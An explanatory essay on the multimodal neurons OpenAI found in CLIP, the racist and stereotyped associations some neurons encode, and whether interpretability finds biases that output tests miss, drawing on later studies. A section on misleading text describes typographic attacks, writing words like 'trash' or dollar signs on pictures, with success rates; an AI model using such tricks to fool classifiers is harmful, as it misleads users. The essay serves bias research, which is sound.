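# CLIP's multimodal neurons and the argument that interpretability exposes model bias

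## CLIP and the neurons that OpenAI found in it

CLIP is an artificial intelligence model, introduced by OpenAI in January 2021, that matches images with text. That March, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that single units inside CLIP, which they called multimodal neurons, respond to a person, place or idea whether it is shown in a photograph or drawing or named in writing. Most of their examples are harmless, but a few of the neurons make offensive associations about a region or a group of people, such as linking the Middle East to terrorism.

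The researchers concluded from this that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might reveal harmful associations before anyone thinks to test for them. An association here means that a model represents two things as related, whether or not its outputs show it. The conclusion is open to dispute because tests of a model's outputs may find the same biases and also measure them, and an association inside a model need not lead to biased behaviour.

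### How CLIP matches images and texts

CLIP consists of two neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple connected units. One network turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the connections between units so that a picture's vector moves closer to the vector of the text paired with it and further from the vectors of other texts.

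For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from public sources on the internet. They searched for texts that contained at least one of 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The texts were what people had already put beside their pictures, not labels written for the dataset, so the training data includes whatever habits and prejudices people have when they caption pictures.

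The training works in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the model computes the cosine similarity of every image vector with every text vector. This is a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way: 1 if their directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles. A batch gives more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Writing Iᵢ for the vector of image i and Tⱼ for the vector of text j, the model's probability that text j belongs to image i is

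p(j | i) = exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tₖ))

where s is a scale factor that the model also learns. Training raises the probability of the true text for each image, and likewise of the true image for each text. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the model predict captions word for word. That learned slowly, since many different texts can accompany one picture, and matching whole texts turned out to be several times more efficient.

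The same matching ability lets CLIP do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories given only as text, with no further training. A user who wants to tell dogs from cats writes "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and the text side turns each sentence into a vector. CLIP then picks the sentence whose vector is closest to that of the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, an older image model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. CLIP used none of those examples. The freedom to write any category matters for bias because the makers of a conventional classifier can inspect its fixed list of labels, whereas OpenAI could not know in advance which categories people would write for CLIP.

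### What the researchers examined, and how

OpenAI trained CLIP in eight versions. Goh and colleagues studied the image side of four models and concentrated on RN50-x4, a mid-sized one that uses about four times the computation of a ResNet-50. They chose a mid-sized model partly because one of their main tools worked poorly on the largest CLIP model, for reasons they could not explain. The image side of RN50-x4 is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in a picture. They studied its last convolutional layer, just before the step that condenses the picture into a single vector for comparison with texts. Each of the layer's roughly 2,560 neurons is one channel, which gives a single number for each image, called the neuron's activation.

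The OpenAI team used three methods to study CLIP's neurons. The first, feature visualization, uses optimization to make an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The team also collected dataset examples, the real images that activate the neuron most. Finally, they rendered English words as images, fed them to CLIP's image side and noted which words activated each neuron most. When the researchers write that a neuron responds to text, they mean text in a picture, which the image side processes without using CLIP's text side.

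Neurons that respond to several kinds of image make trouble for feature visualization, because the optimized picture tends to mix the kinds together or show only one. Goh therefore developed a variant that steers the picture towards a theme such as faces, logos or architecture. The team first trains a simple classifier on an earlier layer to tell images of the theme from ordinary photographs. It then searches for the image x that maximizes

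f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) stands for the activations in the earlier layer, f for the computation from that layer to the chosen neuron, and w for the classifier's weights. The first term is the neuron's own activation. The second rewards features of the theme only to the extent that they contribute to that activation. A face made by this method shows what sort of face activates the neuron. It is weaker evidence of how much the neuron's activation depends on faces, since the method was set up to produce one.

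All these tools favour the strongest responses, so for a few neurons the team also sampled the full range of activations. They divided this range, from most negative to most positive, into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images for each interval from a held-out collection with the same distribution as the training data. Filling the extreme intervals meant searching through millions of images. A labeller who couldn't see the activations picked out the categories that stood out and assigned every image to one of them. This gave an estimate of how probable each category is at each level of activation.

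Blinding stops a labeller from counting a doubtful picture as a hit because the neuron fired strongly for it. It does not prevent bias in the choice of categories, which the researchers acknowledge was informed by their hypothesis about the neuron. One author, Nick Cammarata, labelled more than 1,500 images for these plots, so the categories rest largely on one person's judgement. The plots also show only what share of strongly activating images contain a subject, not how many images of that subject activate the neuron strongly.

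### From Spider-Man to abstract ideas

Neuron 244 of RN50-x4 was the first example the team found. It fires for real spiders, photographs of people in Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". The researchers compared it with a cell that Quiroga and colleagues had described in *Nature* in 2005, found in an epilepsy patient with electrodes in the brain. That cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, writes that the patient heard the name, but Goh and colleagues describe written text and say that Quiroga's later work found the responses to spoken names. For contrast, they show a face-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an earlier image model, which responds to photographs of faces but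 hardly at all to drawings or text.

The parallel with the brain has limits, and the researchers did not press it. They avoided the term "concept neuron" because they feared readers would make too much of it, and they preferred to think of these units as topic detectors that also fire, more weakly, for related things. A Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. The researchers attribute this to the training task. Captioning a photograph from a stadium requires knowing the sport, and captioning a picture of a politician requires knowing who is speaking and what they talk about. Language models group words by topic, and CLIP's image side needs something similar because its output has to match that of the text side.

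The team sorted the neurons by hand into families, naming each neuron after looking at hundreds of images that activated it. Some families cover people, emotions, religions, brands, holidays and fictional universes. Others cover art styles, colours, periods of time, or the number of copies of a thing in the picture. A neuron often responds to its subject in several forms. The yellow neuron responds to the colour and to the words "banana" and "lemon", and a surprise neuron responds to shocked faces, even mostly hidden ones, and to "OMG!". Most of the neurons in a small sample had a recognisable subject, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated things. One fires for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

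Many neurons relate to traits that anti-discrimination law protects. There are neurons for gender and age, one that responds to rainbow flags and the word "LGBT", and others related to disability, pregnancy and parenthood. A "mental illness" neuron fires for words such as "depression" and "therapy" but also for "psycho", and more weakly for sad faces and pictures of drugs. CLIP has few neurons specifically for race, because it mostly represents ethnicity through neurons for parts of the world.

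### The Donald Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

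For the labelled study, the team collected about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. A value of 30 would practically never occur in a bell-shaped distribution, but the activations of these neurons have much thicker tails. In a second experiment, the researchers searched the web for photographs of eleven people giving a speech at a microphone and compared the median activations. Photographs of Mike Pence, Trump's vice-president, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser, activated the neuron less than those of Trump. The researchers thought the ranking matched an ordinary sense of who is associated with whom.

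The neuron also had strongly negative activations for some images, including pictures of musicians such as Eminem, the video game Fortnite, and Black and gay rights. The last category surprised the labeller, but it held only four images. The team therefore searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each term without first looking at their activations. These activations were roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags or photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., had activations of −4 or lower, while a picture of several Black teenagers with raised fists was at −2.5.

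The result was consistent, but it came from only twenty search-engine images, and how much it matters inside CLIP is less clear. The researchers read these values before a step called a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The later stages of the model therefore receive the same zero for a rainbow flag as for any picture whose value is slightly below zero. The negative values are a clue to what the neuron learned from its data, but they are much weaker evidence of what CLIP does with a picture of a rainbow flag.

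### Region neurons

A region neuron responds to content linked to one part of the world: names of countries and cities, architecture, clothing, wildlife, local script, well-known people and faces of the region's most common ethnicity. Many also fire for that part of a world map, even if the map has no labels. The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere, whose neuron responds to moose, bears and coniferous forest, to the US West Coast and New York. The set of regions varies by model. All the models have a neuron for Australia, but in some the United Kingdom is covered only by a Europe neuron.

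Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the neurons are regional. They first counted neurons whose five most activating words were all geographic, and found 64 in RN50-x4, or 2.5%. That count misses neurons that respond to words associated with a region, such as "hockey" for Canada, so they also estimated the regional share among neurons with fewer geographic words. A looser definition would raise the estimate to as high as 8%.

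Searching CLIP neuron by neuron can miss information that the model has. OpenAI reported in the blog post accompanying the article that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identifies the neighbourhood. The team looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none. They suspect that the model spreads such knowledge over many neurons.

RN50-x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa, which the researchers considered more nuanced than they had feared. Still, only about 4% of the regional neurons are for Africa, which has about 15% of the world's people. The researchers studied one of the three neurons using more than 400 labelled images. The article calls it the East Africa neuron in one place but elsewhere says it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the name of a West African country, so the region it represents is a little uncertain.

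The neuron's strong activations come mostly from flags, country names, maps and the logos of television networks. At medium strength, which is far more common, it seems to respond mostly to ethnicity. The researchers suggest that a person's appearance always carries some weak evidence about region, whereas flags are rare but decisive evidence. An auditor who looked only at the top dataset examples would have concluded that the neuron detects flags and place names, and missed what it mostly responds to in ordinary photographs of people. Only the labelled study revealed this, and the team did few such studies.

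### The offensive neurons

Besides the pure region neurons, many neurons respond mainly to another subject and secondarily to a region. Some of these links are innocent, such as a neuron for cold that also fires for the Arctic and one for entrepreneurship that also fires for California. Others seemed to the researchers "Americentric or even racist". OpenAI's blog post singled out three neurons by number as cases that could lead to representational harm, which is harm from depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. The article and the blog post describe these three neurons differently.

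| Neuron | OpenAI's blog post | Article by Goh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1895 | A "Middle East" neuron with an association with terrorism | A terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East; elsewhere a "terrorism/Islam" neuron |
| 395 | An "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America | The same; elsewhere an "illegal immigration" neuron |
| 1257 | A neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas | No mention |

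Assuming that both texts refer to the same unit, their descriptions of neuron 1895 imply different behavior. An ordinary street scene from Cairo might activate the neuron strongly, and so be associated with terrorism, if its main subject is the Middle East, but might barely activate it if its main subject is terrorism. A plot like those the team made for the Trump and Africa neurons could show which description is right. The team published such plots for those two neurons and the mental illness neuron, but for none of the three in the table.

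There is some further evidence that CLIP associates terrorism with Islam. The neuron responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check whether the link went beyond one neuron, the team took the activations of the whole layer for an image of a word, subtracted the average over images of 10,000 English words, and compared the results for different words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that does not itself contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98 merely because both are black text on a white background. The association with Muslims is therefore a property of the layer as a whole, at least for written words. The test did not examine whether photographs of Muslims produce the same association.

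There is less evidence for neuron 1257. OpenAI gives it one sentence, which also mentions earlier photo-tagging incidents in other models; Kahn identifies the system involved as Google's image classification. OpenAI does not say whether CLIP has learned to see a likeness between the two subjects or whether the neuron is polysemantic and responds to each separately. Goh told Kahn that "you definitely see a lot of stereotyping in the model". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that a fairly small number of extra training examples, chosen to break a bad correlation, could correct it. Neither the article nor the blog post reports an attempt to do this.

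Because so little has been published about these three, outsiders have to examine the neurons themselves. OpenAI built Microscope, a public website with pictures of what activates each neuron in a set of well-known image models, so that other researchers could quickly check claims about particular neurons. InfoQ (2020) dates its release to April 2020. In March 2021, OpenAI added every neuron of RN50-x4, with feature visualizations, dataset examples and the texts that correspond most closely to each neuron. In August 2026, OpenAI's page introducing Microscope was still online and had no closure notice, but that does not show that the catalogue itself still works.

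The check does not require the website, because OpenAI also released the weights of RN50-x4, the numbers set in training. Anyone with a modest computer can run photographs through the model and measure the activation of neuron 1257. OpenAI's code for some of the article's diagrams is also public, and was last changed in March 2021, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Outsiders don't have the image collection the team used, so they would have to choose their own photographs, and the result could depend on which ones they chose.

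## The case that looking inside finds bias that tests miss

The OpenAI team came across CLIP's offensive neurons while working out what its units respond to, and they drew a general lesson about how to look for bias. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A behavioural test, which compares a model's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside it, finds only the biases that its designer thought to ask about.
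2. People can have CLIP sort images into any categories they can put into words, so nobody could ask all the questions that matter.
3. A model has a fixed number of neurons, and researchers can list and inspect them without guessing beforehand what they will find.
4. Inspection can therefore suggest biases that nobody suspected.

Goh and colleagues thought that researchers had become fairly alert to bias about race and gender but might overlook other kinds. Their hypothetical example was biased behaviour towards parents when a child's drawing is in the background. They did not test for this, but CLIP does have a neuron that responds to children's drawings and toys as well as to the words "mom" and "dad". A company using such a model to sort stills from video interviews might well check the results for bias by race and gender but not check whether a child's drawing behind the applicant affected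 them.

An auditor could feasibly inspect the neurons one by one, since the layer that the team studied has only about 2,560. Some would be hard to interpret, though. In a sample of 50 neurons, the team judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable so far. Recognising a bias also takes knowledge that the auditor may lack. One feature visualization of a neuron for southern Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers then learned was the name of a South African television drama. They probably wouldn't have thought to test CLIP for it. But they also suspected that the three Africa neurons differed in interesting ways, and admitted that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences. An auditor could likewise miss a prejudice that is familiar in Accra but not in San Francisco.

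### A modest claim and a stronger one

OpenAI cautiously concluded in its blog post that many biased behaviours may be hard to anticipate, and that interpretability tools may help people "preempt potential problems" by finding some associations early. On this view, a neuron gives reason to suspect bias, and a behavioural test can then show whether the model is biased.

The stronger claim is that inspection finds biases that behavioural tests cannot find. That could be true because nobody would think of the right test, or because the outputs look fair on every reasonable test while the bias remains inside the model. OpenAI did not make this claim, and it acknowledged that examining single neurons cannot fully document a model's behaviour.

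Chris Olah, who wrote the article's section on region neurons, has made a similar case about AI safety in general. *Interpretability* (Olah, 2021), written for an Open Philanthropy call for grant proposals, divided possible safety failures into known and unknown problems and called for research that would let auditors "catch unanticipated safety problems". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which developers would examine a model with every available tool before deploying it, and discard it and train another if it had learned the wrong thing. This assumes that the model is not actively deceiving the tools, which seems safe for CLIP. It also requires more of interpretability than OpenAI's blog post did. Finding some problems early is useful, but a developer who relies on an audit to decide whether to deploy a model needs it to find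 most of them.

Researchers had found bias inside models before CLIP, in word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word a vector, and words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. Adding and subtracting these vectors can solve analogies. For example, king minus man plus woman gives something close to queen. The arithmetic can also reproduce stereotypes. Goh and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues whose title gives the example "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker." Goh and colleagues considered CLIP's biases similar to these and studied them by building a kind of word embedding from images of words.

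### Comparing images of words

This method produced the similarity of 0.52 between "Terrorist" and "Muslims", which the team measured after subtracting the average over many words. An example with invented numbers shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose that three neurons have activations (5, 1, 0) for one word and (5, 0.5, 0.87) for another, and that the first neuron merely detects black text on a white background. The cosine similarity is

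(5 × 5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87) / (√26 × √26.01) ≈ 25.5 / 26.0 ≈ 0.98

Almost all of this similarity comes from the two 5s, which every image of a word would share. If the average over all words is (5, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87), and the similarity falls to 0.50. An unrelated word at (5, 0, 1) would score 0.96 against the first word before the subtraction and 0 after it. Because related and unrelated words all score close to 1 before the subtraction, the team's unsubtracted score of 0.98 means very little, but the 0.52 after subtraction is informative.

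Spelling affects these similarities too. The nearest neighbours of "France" include "Paris" but also "Francis", and those of "Xbox" include "Lightbox". "Terrorist" and "Muslims" are not spelled alike, so the similarity between them probably reflects what people write about Muslims. But this is a poor example of an unsuspected bias, because the stereotype was well known long before 2021 and the researchers picked the word "Terrorist" themselves.

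When the researchers combined the region neurons that respond to Russia on a map, the combination also responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that has become a symbol of white nationalism in the United States. They doubted that Russians would see the frog as a symbol of Russia, and took the link to reflect how Americans see the country.

### The neurons behind emotion words

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and the team wanted to know how CLIP recognises the rest. Ignoring where things are in the picture, they approximated the match between an image and a text as

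match = (x_imgᵀ W x_text) / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

Here x_img lists the activations of the neurons in the layer the researchers studied, x_text is the vector for the text, and W is a fixed matrix that connects the two. The top line is bilinear, so for a fixed text it is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The weights are W x_text, one for each neuron, and activating a neuron with a large positive weight makes the image match the text better. The researchers called the approximation "somewhat extreme" because CLIP condenses the image in a more complicated, nonlinear step.

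They calculated these weights for a published list of emotion words, using three prompts per word. For "jealous", the prompts would be "i am feeling jealous", "Me feeling jealous on my face" and "a photo of me with a jealous expression on my face". They then fitted a sparse logistic regression, a classifier that learns to tell the emotion words apart using as few neurons as possible. Finally, they manually removed the neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words).

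This left a small set of neurons for each emotion. "Jealous" combines success and grumpy neurons, and "bored" combines relaxed and grumpy ones. Some sets included neurons for groups of people. "Accepted" draws on an LGBT neuron, "confident" on an overweight neuron and "pressured" on a neuron for Asian culture. These are the article's best examples of bias that few people would have thought to test for. Someone testing CLIP in 2021 would have been unlikely to check whether it matches pictures of overweight people too readily with "confident".

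Because the formula is approximate, the team also tested the model itself. They artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each recipe they displayed while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word increased. This shows that these neurons can affect CLIP's output. But the test covered only one neuron per word, so it confirms the effect of the overweight neuron only if that neuron ranked first for "confident". A blank image with one neuron turned up also differs greatly from a photograph of a person. Goh and colleagues do not report scoring photographs of people of different weights against "I feel confident", which would be the natural next step.

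### Misleading text on objects

The team did test a prediction they drew from the neurons about text written on objects. CLIP's finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. If this neuron helps CLIP recognise piggy banks, dollar signs written over a picture of a dog might make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. When the team tried this, CLIP did classify the dog as a piggy bank.

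To measure how often such attacks succeed, the team wrote a piece of text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's top answer to the intended category. Without the added text, the model classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. The table gives the success rates for a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations.

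| Text on the picture | Intended category | How the team found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Searching class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The team searched by brute force, trying short ImageNet class names to see which worked as attacks. The search also found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library". It required no knowledge of neurons, and "shark" worked better than two of the three attacks that came from neurons. But the search could not have found "trash", "meow" or dollar signs, because they are not class names. A search through a whole dictionary might have found "trash" and "meow".

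It is also unclear how much the idea for the attacks came from studying neurons. The article presents the attacks as a guess prompted by how strongly the neurons respond to text. But its list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read, and with proposing the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Someone could have discovered that from CLIP's outputs alone.

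### A neuron as evidence about undisclosed data

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), a group outside OpenAI, audited LAION-400M, an open collection of images and texts that its makers had filtered with CLIP. They found pornography and racist slurs in the collection, and argued that CLIP was a bad choice of filter, partly because its own training data seemed to contain pornography. OpenAI has not published that data, so they used a neuron in CLIP to draw conclusions about it.

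Their main example was unit 1543 of RN50-x4, which they examined in OpenAI's Microscope. Its feature visualization contained phallic shapes, and the images that activated it most and the texts that matched it best were sexually explicit. The images are the weakest part of this evidence because they come from public collections, ImageNet and a set of Flickr photographs called YFCC. They show what activates the unit but not necessarily what CLIP trained on, although OpenAI's documentation lists YFCC as one of CLIP's data sources. Still, it seems unlikely that the unit would respond so specifically to pornography and its vocabulary if the training data contained neither.

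This was not a complete surprise, since Birhane and colleagues mention online discussions that had raised the same suspicion. Goh and colleagues had also described a neuron that mainly detects pornography, apparently the same one, but they were interested in its secondary role in representing arousal. Researchers may be able to list neurons without first guessing what they will find, but what they conclude from a neuron depends a good deal on what they want to know.

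### Automatic descriptions

All this work relied on people looking at neurons, which becomes slow for a model with many layers. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built a system called MILAN that writes a short description of each neuron in an image model. It collects the 15 images that activate the neuron most, marks the regions that do so, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

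log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe the marked regions E as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use that description for any neuron. The second term, with λ set to 0.2, lowers the score of phrases that would fit almost anything. The system estimates both probabilities from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 neurons.

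The researchers used MILAN to audit 12 image classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect privacy. They searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 neurons that respond to faces, only a third fewer than the 213 in models trained on the ordinary pictures. Several of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female or Asian faces. The audit started from a question about faces, much as a behavioural test would, but the researchers discovered the stronger response to particular groups only when they looked at the neurons.

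Searching descriptions is risky if the descriptions are incomplete. One neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. A similar omission for CLIP's neuron 1257 would hide the link that makes it offensive.

MILAN also helped with misleading text. The team trained a small classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct label written in the corner, then tested it on pictures with random labels written there. Deleting 13 neurons whose MILAN descriptions mentioned text raised its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

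### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

To avoid the problem of polysemantic neurons, recent audits often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units, each meant to stand for one concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a version of OpenAI's argument for these units. They accept that simpler methods often work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but they think sparse autoencoders are most useful for listing concepts that nobody specified. Their argument supports the modest claim. Once researchers have named a concept, they can use ordinary tests to check whether it matters and no longer need the activations.

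*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) followed this pattern with a version of CLIP adapted to pictures of skin lesions. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's image vectors to recognise melanoma. They estimated how much each autoencoder unit contributed to a prediction by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Two of the most influential units responded to a red or pink tint in the background. When the researchers altered the red colouring in the test pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, so the classifier missed about twice as many cancers, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This is a good example of discovery by inspection because nobody had to suspect redness beforehand, though the bias concerns the colour of a picture and not a group of people.

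For race, the closest example comes from language models. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for the autoencoder unit that best predicts from hospital notes that a patient is Black. In Google's Gemma 2, this unit responds to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they raised its activation, the share of patients the model classified as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in a smaller version of Gemma 2 and by 80 in a larger one. Raising the activation of a unit for white patients made little difference. Ahsan and Wallace had set out to study race, but they learned of the specific associations by looking at what activates the unit.

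The best support for the stronger claim comes from *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a study of mortgage decisions. It tested the language model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or a typically white name. Approval rates were equal, so the model passed a careful behavioural test. However, the average difference between the model's activations for the two sets of applications grew from layer to layer. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations in sensitive layers could reverse nearly all the decisions. The effect was asymmetric. For example, pushing the activations for white applicants towards the Black pattern changed decisions, while the reverse had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

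These interventions were large, at 5 to 40 times the average difference, so they show what someone could make the model do, not how it treats ordinary applications. The study was also looking for racial bias from the start. Sparse autoencoders failed to trace the difference to particular units, so an auditor checking units one by one might well have missed it. Another of the study's experiments suggests that behavioural tests could find this bias. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model revise the prompt repeatedly, and it found wordings that led Gemma 3 to disadvantage Black applicants without asking for a biased decision. This kind of search needs access only to the prompts and the decisions.

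## The case that testing outputs finds the same bias and measures it

Researchers have also found CLIP's best-known offensive associations by testing its outputs, and for some of these they measured how often CLIP gave an offensive answer. Examining a neuron doesn't show that rate, so an auditor with good output tests may have little need to study the model's internals. None of the researchers cited below argues against interpretability, and several use it, but their results can be used to support this reply to OpenAI.

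### OpenAI's test with added labels

For the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues had the model classify 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They added some offensive labels, such as "gorilla" and "criminal", to FairFace's own. CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures a non-human label. The rate was about 14% for people labelled Black and below 8% for every other racial group. CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

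The fact that neuron 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas doesn't show how often CLIP confuses them. The output test comes closer, but its 14% figure combines all the non-human labels, so we can't tell from it how often CLIP chose "gorilla".

The test also came slightly before the neuron article. OpenAI's launch post of January 2021, *CLIP*, already included results from tests with offensive labels. Goh and colleagues published their article on neurons on 4 March, and in it they thank Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger, two of the OpenAI researchers who studied CLIP's biases from its outputs. Neuron 1257 is therefore a poor example of a bias that nobody had thought to test for. Someone at OpenAI had already put "gorilla" on a list of labels, probably because of the earlier photo-tagging incidents that the company mentions in its blog post *multimodal neurons*.

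### What one more label changes

Defenders of interpretability can reply that the rate measured in the same series of tests depended on the labels used. With one set of labels, OpenAI found that CLIP put about 32.3% of people aged 20 or under in an offensive category. When the researchers added the label "child", the rate fell to about 8.7%.

Adding a label does not change how closely a picture matches the existing ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a boy has a similarity of 0.22 to "criminal" and 0.21 to the correct label for his race, so CLIP labels it "criminal". If "child" is added and scores 0.25, CLIP will label the photograph "child" instead, though its similarity to "criminal" is still 0.22. Adding a harmless label can only lower the rate of offensive labels. A company that tested CLIP with "child" on the list might therefore think the model fairly safe, while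 a customer who left the word out would get offensive labels more often.

This supports OpenAI's point that a test depends on what its designer thinks to ask. But the researchers discovered the problem by running a test twice, which takes little effort. They probably could not have learned from inspecting neurons that one word would cut the rate by almost three quarters.

### Longer lists of words

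Testers can avoid this dependence on rival labels by measuring similarity directly and ignoring which label wins. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, did this with 374 words in ten categories of bias, including crime, health, occupation and religion. They took words from earlier studies of bias and asked the language model GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40% of its suggestions. They turned each word into a caption, such as "a photo of a homemaker", and compared it with the faces in FairFace. The score for a caption c and a group G is

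score(c, G) = (mean similarity of c to faces in G − mean similarity of c to all other faces) / standard deviation of c's similarity to all faces

A score of 1 means the group's average is one standard deviation above everyone else's. Adding "child" to the list would not change the score for "criminal".

The researchers tested four versions of CLIP. One was OpenCLIP, which other developers trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion images with text. In OpenCLIP, Middle Eastern faces scored 1.05 for "terrorist". No other racial group in the published results scored above 0.4 for any crime-related word. Latino faces scored 0.64 for "undocumented". In OpenAI's own CLIP, "terrorist" was also much closer to Middle Eastern men than to other groups. These are roughly the associations that OpenAI had reported for neurons 1895 and 395.

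Hamidieh and colleagues also found a bias that, they write, nobody had described in such models before. More than half of the 100 faces that OpenCLIP matched best with "homemaker" were Indian women. If all 14 combinations of race and gender had come up equally often, about seven would have been. The researchers had to think of the word "homemaker", but they did not have to guess which group the model would associate with it, because they compared every word with every group. So the claim that a test finds only what its designer asks about is too strong, at least for a test built like this one.

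This test can still miss biases. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of words has a Western slant. FairFace pictures show little besides a face, so the test could not have found OpenAI's hypothetical bias against parents with a child's drawing on the wall.

### Religion, nationality and disability

Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, looked for bias beyond race and gender. They collected 250 photographs from Flickr for each of 14 groups, defined by religion, nationality, disability or sexual orientation, and compared them with 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant words. CLIP's two closest words for pictures related to Islam were "impoverished" and "terrorist". The closest word for Arab pictures was also "terrorist", and the closest for Mexican pictures were "undocumented", "greed" and "illegal".

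To measure the bias, the researchers calculated how much closer each picture was to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones. They then subtracted the second group's average from the first's and divided the result by the standard deviation over both groups. A positive number means CLIP links the first group more closely with unpleasant words. They repeated the measurement with pleasant and unpleasant pictures in place of the words. This version uses only CLIP's image side, where the multimodal neurons are.

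| Groups compared | Pictures with words | Pictures with pictures | Pictures with words, after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim and Christian | 1.72 | 1.61 | 0.57 |
| Jewish and Christian | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.75 |
| Arab and American | 1.28 | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| Mexican and American | 1.13 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Mental disability and no disability | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| LGBTQ and heterosexual | 1.67 | 1.46 | 0.92 |

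These differences are large, but they may not all reflect prejudice against the groups. The researchers found the photographs by keyword, so pictures of two religions may also differ in how much poverty or conflict they show. Some of the unpleasant words are also ambiguous. "Oppression" ranks high for Islam and "prejudice" for gay people, and CLIP could have learned either association from captions sympathetic to the group.

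The last column shows how a measurement can be used to check whether a repair has worked. Janghorbani and de Melo removed 54 of the numbers in CLIP's vectors, about a tenth of them. They chose the ones whose removal most reduced this same score, so the column probably overstates how well the method works. Even so, the bias against Mexicans fell by only about a quarter. Hamidieh and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. The adjustment would have counted as a success in a test for gender bias alone, but the adjusted version linked Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" even more strongly than the original did.

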